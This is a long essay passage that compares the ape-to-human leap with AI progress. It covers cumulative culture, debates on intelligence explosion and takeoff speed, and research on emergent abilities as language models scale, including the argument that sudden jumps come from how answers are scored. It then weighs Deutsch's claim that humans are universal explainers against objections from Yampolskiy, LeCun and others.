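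Apes do have traditions. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. It also describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The relocated sheep didn't migrate at first, but over several generations they travelled further and got better at finding fresh grass at higher altitudes. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* reports that Schofield and colleagues reviewed 50 years of sweet-potato washing by Japanese macaques and concluded that these monkeys have cumulative culture "at least in a simple form". The claim is controversial, as are similar claims about other animals.

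Henrich's model is consistent with both the traditions and their limits. A very easy skill has a low ratio, so even a small group of poor learners can keep it going or improve it slightly. Harder skills disappear as fast as clever individuals invent them. Cumulative culture would then be a difference of degree in the skills a species can sustain, but it would look like a difference in kind between apes and humans because humans keep adding skills.

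Obstacles other than poor copying could also hold a species back. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a model in which learning from others takes hold only when individuals have an intermediate amount of capacity. Below that range, they might be able to copy, but their companions know too little to be worth copying. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* suggests that refining an existing behaviour often brings no benefit, and that most animals may be unable to judge when it will.

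Heyes agrees that human babies start with some genetic advantages, including more powerful general learning and memory and more interest in faces and voices. So even the strongest version of the cultural view includes a difference in brains. It differs from theories of a single decisive ability in how specialised it takes that difference to be. Nobody can say what percentage of the gap is due to culture, because a brain would achieve very little if it couldn't learn from others or had nobody to learn from.

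### The leap from ape to human and the growth of AI

Yudkowsky (2013) thinks human evolution is a sign of how fast machines could improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks how much a mind would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If each improvement took far more work than the last, progress would soon stall. He points out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is heavily oversimplified, but says a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

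Time alone is a poor measure of difficulty here. If Henrich is right that culture made larger brains more useful, natural selection for them would have strengthened as culture grew. The later step could then have been much harder than the earlier one and still taken no longer.

Yudkowsky's other argument is stronger. People developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how their neurons process information, whereas a machine might do all three. The cultural view supports this argument, because if people achieved so much with the same brains, their history is a poor guide to what a mind that could also improve its hardware might do.

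The economist Robin Hanson expects slower and more widely shared progress. In Yudkowsky's description of this position, which he notes Hanson hasn't confirmed, any one machine would be a small part of an economy of over seven billion people, and AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. That growth could still be fast, since Hanson has predicted that such an economy could take between a month and a year to double.

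Hanson also explains the human leap by noting that early humans couldn't pass useful genes for brain development to chimpanzees, so they kept their advantage. Human societies, by contrast, copy one another's inventions, which limits how far ahead the first inventor can get. Hanson therefore asks what would stop a machine's discoveries from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answers that people couldn't install a better brain algorithm even if a machine gave them one. That is a good reply for improvements in hardware, but people could still use a drug or a theorem that a machine had discovered.

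A computer can copy a file exactly, so both α and β in Henrich's model are zero for machines. A single machine could therefore keep everything it had learned without a large society. But it would gain nothing from lucky copying mistakes and would have to find improvements some other way.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the leap from ape to human is weak evidence about how suddenly machines will improve. He says evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, do science or accumulate culture, so a few simple changes could have improved these abilities enormously. AI developers, however, select for usefulness all along. They should therefore find the easy improvements early, and each new system should be only somewhat more useful than the one before.

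This is a good reason not to expect the same sudden jump. But Christiano accepts that features nobody is selecting for can change quickly, so his argument is weaker for any ability that developers neither aim at nor measure. His argument also concerns only the speed of progress, so a machine that improved gradually could still end up differing from humans in kind.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding attacks the comparison with apes more directly. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he argues that modern humans differ in kind from chimpanzees because they have symbolic language and build on the technology of earlier generations. In both cases humans went from nothing to something, a step he thinks nobody can repeat. A machine might predict the planets' movements slightly better than astronomers do, but this would be a small gain compared with going from no physics to modern physics. He adds that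 both leaps happened through culture, mainly between early and modern humans rather than between chimpanzees and early humans.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that people differ more from one another than the comparison suggests. Chess ratings run from about 300 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, and he cites estimates that the best possible player would reach about 3,600. On that scale, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But most experts believe chess is a theoretical draw, which would mean that even a perfect player can't force a win against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. That would limit how high ratings can go, and nobody has shown that science or engineering has a similar limit.

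Vinding is right that most of what modern humans can do came from culture, but he underrates the earlier change in brains. Without that change there would have been no such culture, as the apes raised in human homes show. His claim that the step from nothing to something can't be repeated is also weaker than it sounds. Writing was another such step, and it came long after language. Each step can happen only once, but that doesn't limit how many different steps there could be.

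Vinding could answer that people invented writing without a new kind of brain. If culture can keep giving people new abilities this way, a machine would exceed humans in kind only if it could do something that no amount of further culture would let humans do.

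## What happens when artificial networks are made larger

Researchers can change the number of parameters in an artificial network while keeping its training text and design the same. Nobody can do a comparable experiment with chimpanzees, which would mean breeding one with twice the usual number of neurons and no other differences. Researchers can also keep a network's size fixed and change the text or the design, or train the same network many times. The Pythia language models, for example, range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their developers saved copies throughout training, and several of the smaller sizes exist in ten versions that started from different random values.

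Experiments that make artificial networks larger are the best way to test whether extra hardware can produce a new kind of ability without a richer culture.

### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of apparent cases of emergent abilities, defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller models don't. In these cases, test scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. On one arithmetic test, which included adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion, so the size at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task.

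Another test is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. But greater size turned out to be enough, because Google's PaLM scored better than chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, with no major change in design.

Design also seems to matter. One team found that training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon found the same benefit in smaller models with a different design.

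### A ten-digit answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model must write a ten-digit number and gets credit only when every digit is right, its chance of success is the chance of finishing a chain of ten steps, as worked out earlier.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that all ten are right |
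|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per digit rises by 15 percentage points from each row to the next, but the last step raises the final score far more than the other two combined. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on about nine out of ten tests with 100 questions.

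Schaeffer and colleagues put this in terms of size. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has *N* parameters and its average error per token falls smoothly as (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *α* is negative, its chance of getting one token right is

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*),

and its chance of getting *L* tokens right is about *p*^*L*. The longer the answer, the steeper the apparent jump.

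"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using four sizes of GPT-3. When wrong digits were counted instead of wrong answers, multiplication and addition improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases of emergence. Over 92% of the emergent abilities there appeared under two scores, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for ranking the right option first.

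Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scores can jump too, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most likely one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers by the probability it gave the right option, those jumps also disappeared.

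They don't claim that every jump is an artefact, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other studies have questioned how widely their result applies. A smooth score also doesn't make the harsh one wrong. If one digit of a ten-digit phone number is wrong, the call won't reach the right person. Gradual improvement on each digit can therefore still amount to a difference in kind in practice, as it can in other long chains of steps.

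### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Most studies train one network at each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

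At many sizes, the networks either learned a method that carried over to longer numbers or did not, and few were in between. This split remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score based on the worst error in each answer. Single-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they were trained on but, however wide, always failed on longer numbers. Successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers, but their share then grew gradually and passed half only at larger sizes.

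The networks needed at least three layers to learn the method. Beyond that threshold, extra size mainly improved their odds of learning it. A single series of networks would usually have shown the threshold in the wrong place.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model. They reset part of Qwen2.5 to random values 80 times and retrained it on news articles mixed with exam questions. With half a billion parameters and 10% exam questions, some runs scored near zero and others did at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run did about as well as guessing or better. The difference between the low-scoring and higher-scoring runs was mostly just the ability to give an answer in the required format.

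In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside the Pythia models when an ability appears. These models are Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and have units called attention heads that control how much each word draws on each earlier word. One task was to continue a sequence that had already occurred in the text. The chance of a correct continuation stayed tiny for much of the training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this jump varied with the random start. All ten versions with 160 million parameters learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did.

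The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy just after the leap and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the new ability. The earlier copy had the same hardware and nearly everything else it needed, but it hadn't learned which parts of its input to attend to.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network to compute each digit of a string of 0s and 1s from three digits of an earlier string. Without help, it improved in sudden steps, but when they biased its attention towards the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once. A network's failure is therefore weak evidence that it is too small. Similarly, four-year-olds who fail a relational task may pass once an adult gives them the right word. Hardware still matters, partly because larger networks learn more easily, finding the pattern sooner and more reliably.

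Abilities can appear suddenly without any increase in a network's size. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes networks that acquired skills in the same order in every training run. They first learned the punctuation of the problems and then learned to copy relevant facts, each in a sharp step. More advanced skills, such as ruling out wrong answers, developed gradually and together.

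### Longer tasks and the record up to 2026

In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models kept a running total through a series of easy steps, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. The benefit showed no sign of shrinking between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and combining several answers from a smaller model didn't produce the same improvement.

Raising accuracy per step from about 97.9% to 98.9% doubles the number of steps a network can complete in half of its attempts, from 32 to 64, according to the formula for chains of steps. Networks can therefore improve steadily on long tests even when their progress on short ones seems to be running out.

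Larger models were still sensitive to their own earlier errors. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when the record of earlier turns contained mistakes, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Removing the old answers from the record helped.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on more realistic work, including software engineering. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction to METR's method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability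 advancing?* (2026) estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models have an 80% chance of completing doubles about every four months.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The time horizons therefore can't be used to tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

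The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate nearly doubled around April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Growth has stayed close to that rate since.

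These records show that capable systems have improved quickly and fairly steadily, but they don't isolate the effect of size. Companies also changed the training data, the training method and the tools the model could use from one model to the next, and they rarely publish the number of parameters.

### What a smooth average can hide

An index can change steadily even when particular skills change suddenly. If a test covers 1,000 skills equally and a model suddenly masters one of them, the average rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn separate skills this way, roughly in order of how often the skills are useful. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites supporting work in which researchers split a model's average error by type of example and found sudden improvements that the average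 had hidden. It cautions that a jump on one task could still reflect several partial changes inside the model.

Skills may also depend on one another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models' performance on 91 small tasks during training. Some tasks were simple, like turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple ones, like turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models mostly learned combined tasks after their parts. They also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, where 1 would mean identical orders. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late.

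The agreement in the order of skills held only when Liu and colleagues dated each skill by when a model reached a fixed accuracy. It disappeared when they used a fraction of the model's own best score instead, so the shared order may partly reflect how hard the tasks are. Still, they could use a model's results on tasks it represented similarly inside the network to predict fairly well how it would improve on a combined task, without testing it on that task during training. New abilities may be easier to predict than Wei and colleagues thought, at least when they combine familiar skills.

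*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a very small example, a network that received 32 binary digits and had three tasks. It had to determine whether the first two digits differed, whether the next two differed, and whether the number of 1s among all four was odd. It made no progress on the last task until it performed the other two perfectly. Someone who tested only the last task would have seen the network fail for a long time and then succeed for no apparent reason. The paper considers two explanations: the last task may build on the others, or it may simply be slower to learn.

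A more general model suggests how steady learning could produce a sudden gain in what a mind can do with its skills. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) arranges skills in levels, from basic to advanced, and links two skills on the same level at random if a model can combine them directly. Large random networks have a well-known threshold. If skills have fewer than one link each on average, they form only small, separate clusters. Above one link, a single giant cluster appears. With an average of *k* links, the share *S* of skills that belong to it satisfies

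*S* = 1 − *e*^(−*kS*).

For *k* = 1 the share is zero, for *k* = 1.5 it is 58%, and for *k* = 2 it is 80%. A modest increase in links therefore turns isolated skills into one large set that a mind can combine. Because the model has several levels, the same change could happen again higher up, and the fourth step of the argument about machines depends on this. But real skills probably don't link at random, and the model doesn't establish that there are levels above those people have reached.

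So steady progress on Epoch's index doesn't rule out new kinds of ability, but it isn't evidence of hidden jumps either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a supposed jump with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for changes inside the model that come before the visible improvement.

### Size compared with design, data and training

The gap between two designs can depend on size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much computation Transformers needed to reach a given prediction error with how much was needed by LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. At a lower error, which both could reach only with more computation, it needed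 29 times as much.

The ratio grows because the error falls faster for Transformers. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to *C*^(−*a*) for an LSTM trained with *C* units of computation, and to *C*^(−*b*) for a Transformer, where *b* is larger than *a*. To match a Transformer trained with *C* units, an LSTM needs computation proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*). The ratio is therefore proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1), which increases with *C*.

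Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that improvements in methods since the LSTM had made training 3,360 times as efficient. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of text contributed a factor of 3.7, and the smaller refinements they included contributed 2.6. The extrapolation is long because their largest network had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slopes would change the result a lot.

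Even so, the finding complicates the question of whether size or design matters more. A better design may help little in a small network but enormously in a large one. If the same is true of brains, there may be no fixed answer to how much of the human advantage comes from extra neurons and how much from better wiring.

Training text has also mattered. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, because the 2019 design was already a Transformer. Patel and Han warn that their models were small, and that small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected text. They also think newer designs helped mainly by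 making much larger training runs possible, which their comparison couldn't measure.

Changing the training method can matter more than any plausible change in size. Sinha and colleagues tested how many additions a model can do before it replies. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably do more than six when it had to answer immediately. R1, a version of the same model trained to reason at length first, managed over 100, a difference that a comparison of hardware alone would have missed.

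### How far the results apply to brains

In the Qwen experiment, tripling the number of parameters turned a skill that only some runs learned into one that every run learned. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but the difference in language between them does not fit this pattern. Near a threshold, some of the smaller networks usually succeed. Nearly all children learn to talk in full sentences, but no ape has, and even Kanzi, who may have come closest, fell well short. Either the threshold for language is sharper than the thresholds in these networks, or something other than the number of neurons separates the two species.

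Parameters are also more like the connections between neurons than like neurons themselves, and a human cortex may have eight times as many connections as a chimpanzee's. Brains also learn from far less text. Liu and colleagues tracked their models through as many as a trillion tokens, and a person hearing two tokens a second would need about 16,000 years to hear that many.

The difference that matters most to the argument about superhuman minds is that language models learn from what people have written. The abilities Wei and colleagues listed, such as arithmetic, following instructions and answering exam questions, are all things people could already do and had described at length. When larger networks crossed the thresholds for those abilities, their training text already contained human culture. Apes have no such text to learn from, and a machine that went beyond human abilities would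 eventually run out of human examples.

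## Whether humans can already understand anything that can be understood

Running out of human examples would matter most if the machine could reach a kind of understanding that people can't. The physicist David Deutsch thinks it couldn't, because people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. In his view, even the cleverest possible machine would be another universal explainer.

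### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made his case in the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and spelled it out in interviews with two podcasters, Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) and Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*. It has six steps:

1. A computer could simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a brain or in the circuits of a thinking machine.
2. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and no other kind of computation can do more.
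3. The human brain is universal, since a person with pencil and paper can follow any program line by line.
4. So the hardware of a superior mind can beat a human's only in speed and memory.
5. People can add to their own speed and memory.
6. So people could understand anything that the superior mind understands.

Harris objected by imagining an alien that tries to teach humans everything there is to know and gets no further than a person teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered that a chicken's neurons aren't much slower than ours, and that it fails because it has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is. People know both, and they can enlarge their memory, as they have been doing for thousands of years, even if the alien's knowledge took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes. Language lets several people work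 on one problem, writing stores what they would forget, computers speed up the work, and implants might one day extend the brain. The alien would therefore be wrong to declare its knowledge forever beyond humans.

Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee's brain already has enough memory to hold a human mind, and that very intricate surgery on its neurons could put one there. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who trace human abilities to greater information capacity, would presumably disagree. If Deutsch is right, a chimpanzee has universal hardware and still understands no physics. Universal hardware therefore isn't enough for understanding, and Deutsch needs a separate argument about the program it runs.

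Nielsen's *Interesting problems* treats the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the claim that a computer could simulate any physical process, as an open problem. If the principle were false, some mind might use a process that no program could imitate. But nobody has found such a process, and if somebody did, people could presumably build devices that use it too. The other steps of the argument are easier to dispute.

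### Following a program without understanding it

A nine-year-old can learn the rule that you may write down "B" if you already have "if A then B" and "A". With enough rules like this, she could check every line of a long proof without knowing what the letters stand for or why anyone wanted the result.

The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980. A man in a room answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules in a book, without understanding a word. Many of Searle's critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and notes. That reply may be enough to defend the idea that computation can amount to understanding, but it doesn't help Deutsch, because the man still doesn't know any Chinese. Likewise, if someone ran a superior mind's program by hand, any understanding of the result would belong to the simulated mind, not to the person.

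Deutsch told Patel that his argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software. He doesn't claim that following a program is the same as understanding it. For the software part, he responds in his book to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers will remove it. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

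Deutsch's argument overlooks the possibility that some things have explanations no human can follow, just as no chimpanzee can follow quantum theory, which explains a great deal. He is right that we have no reason to believe this of any particular thing, but that doesn't show that there are no such things. His best reply is probably that chimpanzees are a bad example, because they don't explain anything. Rees needs an example of a mind that can explain some things but could never explain others. Nobody has a clear case of one, although McGinn's theory of cognitive closure describes how such a mind could exist.

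### Writing, notation and implants

When you do long division on paper, the paper adds to your memory by holding the digits, but you do every step and can say why. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A calculator does the steps for you, though you still know what division is. A program that prints a million-line proof gives you an answer and perhaps a reason to trust it, but you follow very little of the reasoning.

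Paper also extends storage more than working memory. A learner that can take in only three letters at a time would still miss the pattern in ABAB, even with the letters written down. A symbol would help, because a learner that writes X for AB has only XX to take in.

Mathematical notation lets one symbol stand for several simpler ones, and the effect multiplies with each layer of definitions. Suppose a person can think about four things at once, and each symbol stands for four simpler ones. Ten layers of definitions then cover 4¹⁰ basic items, or about a million, and twenty layers cover about a trillion. Human working memory may therefore set no limit on the size of a theory, provided that the theory can be divided into parts that make sense a few at a time. Most of what people understand can be divided this way, but perhaps only because people couldn't have understood it otherwise. A theory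 in which a thousand quantities all depended on one another, with no useful groups among them, could not.

Deutsch argues that even if mathematical insight, or whatever the aliens have, depends on a special piece of brain, people born without that piece could still gain the insight. The piece exchanges signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that worked out the right signals and chemicals could replace it.

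That is plausible, but it uses the word "can" loosely. If people can understand something because a surgeon could install the missing part, then chimpanzees can understand quantum theory, since Deutsch thinks a surgeon could install a human mind in one. But humans, unlike chimpanzees, could design the missing part or build something that designs it. Bostrom already grants that humans have this indirect reach, so he and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. Patel objected that expanding a brain's speed and memory isn't so easy. Deutsch had told Harris that it is easy "in principle", because no law of physics forbids it.

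### Whether all humans are universal

Patel also asked whether people who struggle with much simpler things could explain quantum computing. He cited figures from a national survey in which 21–24% of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch said yes. Brain damage can put such things out of reach, but he doesn't think such a large share of the population could have defective hardware. He thinks they lack the right program, and that acquiring it would mean learning a culture as well as a skill. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that something inborn matters. Deutsch suggested that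 an unmeasured factor might explain this, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half.

That seems a stretch, but the twin figures don't refute Deutsch. They describe how people's scores vary under the upbringings that exist, not what someone could learn from 500 years of the best possible teaching. His claim survives because it has no time limit, but it is hard to see what result could count against it.

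Harris imagined that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100, and that the survivors' descendants had never scored any higher. In that case, he said, nobody would have discovered the theory of computation. Deutsch replied that this nightmare had happened, and had lasted for almost the whole of human existence, because people had the capacity for science all along but the wrong culture. His best support is the long delay between modern brains and modern science, since a toolmaker 40,000 years ago might reasonably have thought quantum theory beyond human understanding. But the historical record contains only the problems that people managed to solve, so it can't show whether there are others they never will solve.

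In online debates about whether humans are universal, meaning able to understand anything that can be understood, critics often ask where universality begins. If it takes an IQ of 90, they ask what changes between 89 and 90. If there is no sharp threshold, they argue, a machine might be more universal than any person. Defenders reply that a broken laptop doesn't prove that computers aren't universal. They also expect the threshold to lie near the bottom of the human range, because the first species to cross it would be the first to build a civilisation. By the same reasoning, though, humans are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build one. That leaves plenty of room for faster minds with more memory, but it isn't evidence of a second threshold above the human range.

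Another objection is that an ant's brain might count as a universal computer too. The usual answer is that you can teach a person how a universal computer works, but not an ant. That is true, but it moves the claim from what a brain can compute to what a mind can learn. Turing proved that one machine can imitate every other machine of its type. Nobody seems to have proved anything similar about learners or explainers.

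Defenders of Deutsch's view make a stronger case when they ask for a counterexample. Chimpanzees could never launch a rocket, so defenders ask what useful thing a machine could do that human civilisation never could, even with unlimited time. Nobody has given a convincing answer. Critics reply that this is to be expected, because humans couldn't think of such an example. But people can often state a problem clearly without being able to solve it, so the lack of examples is weak evidence for Deutsch's view.

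### When more time is not enough

Deutsch qualified his claim about running any program by telling Patel that many travelling-salesman problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. In these problems, a salesman has to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. Every known method that always finds the shortest route needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of cities, at least in the worst cases.

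To see why this qualification matters, suppose a person can do one step a second and a machine can do a trillion. The table gives the largest problem each could finish in a year, depending on how the number of steps grows with the problem's size, *n*.

| Steps needed | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 32 million | 32 billion billion |
| *n*² | 5,600 | 5.6 billion |
| 2ⁿ | 24 | 64 |

A problem of size 64 in the bottom row would take the machine about seven months and the person 585 billion years, over 40 times the age of the universe. Both would be running the same program, and the person could do any single step. They differ only in speed, but in practice only the machine can solve the problem.

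The machine is also limited in the bottom row, where being a trillion times faster raises the largest problem size it can solve only from 24 to 64. A problem of size 100 would take it 40 billion years. If having good ideas mostly means searching through exponentially many possibilities, a much faster mind might not get much further than a human one.

A better method can make a far bigger difference than speed. With a method that took *n*² steps instead of 2ⁿ, the person could solve the problem of size 64 in 4,096 steps, or a little over an hour. A mind can also teach its methods to another mind, but not its speed. So whether humans could learn a superior mind's methods matters more than how fast it thinks.

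The e-book chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that human ability is an accidental marker for intelligence rather than a natural plateau. The causes it mentions are how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through a birth canal. Deutsch could accept both, since they are limits on speed and memory.

### Yampolskiy's automata

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks humans will never understand some of a superintelligence's explanations. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he compares humans and superintelligences to different classes of automata, which are idealised computing machines. Each class can do things that the class below can't do however long it runs. For example, a machine with a fixed number of states can't recognise patterns nested to arbitrary depth.

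Theorists usually put people in the most powerful class of automata, with Turing machines. Yampolskiy cites work by Blum and Vempala suggesting that people can, in practice, do only a much more restricted kind of computation. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, so a machine that held a trillion would seem to them to have infinite memory. People would therefore fail to understand some of its explanations, he says, just as simpler automata fail to process some of what more powerful ones can.

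He then concedes that humans and superintelligences are in the same class "theoretically, given infinite time". This gives up the formal argument and leaves only an analogy. The analogy isn't very close, because the formal test puts every machine with a fixed memory in the lowest class, whether it holds seven items or a trillion. Yampolskiy also mentions hypercomputers, imaginary machines that could compute what no Turing machine can, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

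The practical point is still a good one. Looking at a trillion items for one second each would take about 32,000 years. Notation could shorten this enormously, but only if the items fell into groups.

Yampolskiy's other arguments apply to machines as much as to people. He appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements about numbers have no proof in a given formal system, which limits a superintelligence too. He also argues from compression. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. If a decision is like a string that can't be shortened that much, the only fully accurate account of it is about as long as the data it came from.

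But then nobody has an explanation of the data, and the machine can only store it. Deutsch can reasonably say there is nothing to understand. The difficult case for him is an explanation that is far shorter than the data but still far too long for a person.

Yampolskiy also proposes a barrier at an IQ of about 250, since no one has scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with one another and don't measure how much intelligence a concept requires. His comparison with five-year-olds who ask where babies come from is also weak, because most of them eventually understand the full answer, even though adults first give them a simplified one.

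### LeCun and Hassabis

Two well-known AI researchers had much the same argument in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, then the outgoing chief AI scientist at Meta, had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, reported on 20 December that LeCun didn't think even humans were really generalists. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he had already called human intelligence "quite specialized".

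The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could in theory learn anything computable.

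LeCun's example was chess. He said humans are terrible at it because they lack the speed and memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. He added that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best player ever, has limited memory and time for each move.

Two months later, LeCun and several co-authors responded at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, they have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people think their own intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

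Humans can certainly understand only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but the same is true of any other mind or machine. Writing down an arbitrary rule that takes 30 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes or no requires one bit for each combination of inputs, or about a billion bits. With 300 inputs, it would require more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. No physical machine could hold most such rules, and most of them have no pattern to understand anyway. The vast number of possible problems therefore doesn't put machines above humans. It would matter, though, if a machine could understand something important that people never could.

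People can't match the best chess programs, but they understand the game and know how a program searches, so chess isn't an example of that. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that some animals echolocate far better than humans can. But humans, unlike bats, have worked out how bats do it. Both examples are about performance, while Deutsch's claim is about explanation, so he and LeCun could both be right.

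### What "can" has to mean

Suppose the alien's terabyte is a single theory in plain English that nobody can shorten. At an ordinary reading speed of about 25 characters a second, one person would need nearly 1,300 years to read it, without sleep. A thousand people could split it up and finish in about fifteen months. They might then understand it the way engineers understand an airliner, with each person knowing one part and trusting the others. If the theory couldn't be divided into parts like this, nobody would understand it, even though each person might understand their own pages.

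Whether humans can understand anything that can be understood depends on what "can" means. For Deutsch, it covers anything people could do after adding whatever memory, speed or new brain parts they needed, and Hassabis likewise assumes enough time, memory and data. Yampolskiy and LeCun mean people with their current brains and lifespans. In that sense humans obviously can't understand everything, but each better notation or implant might move the limit.

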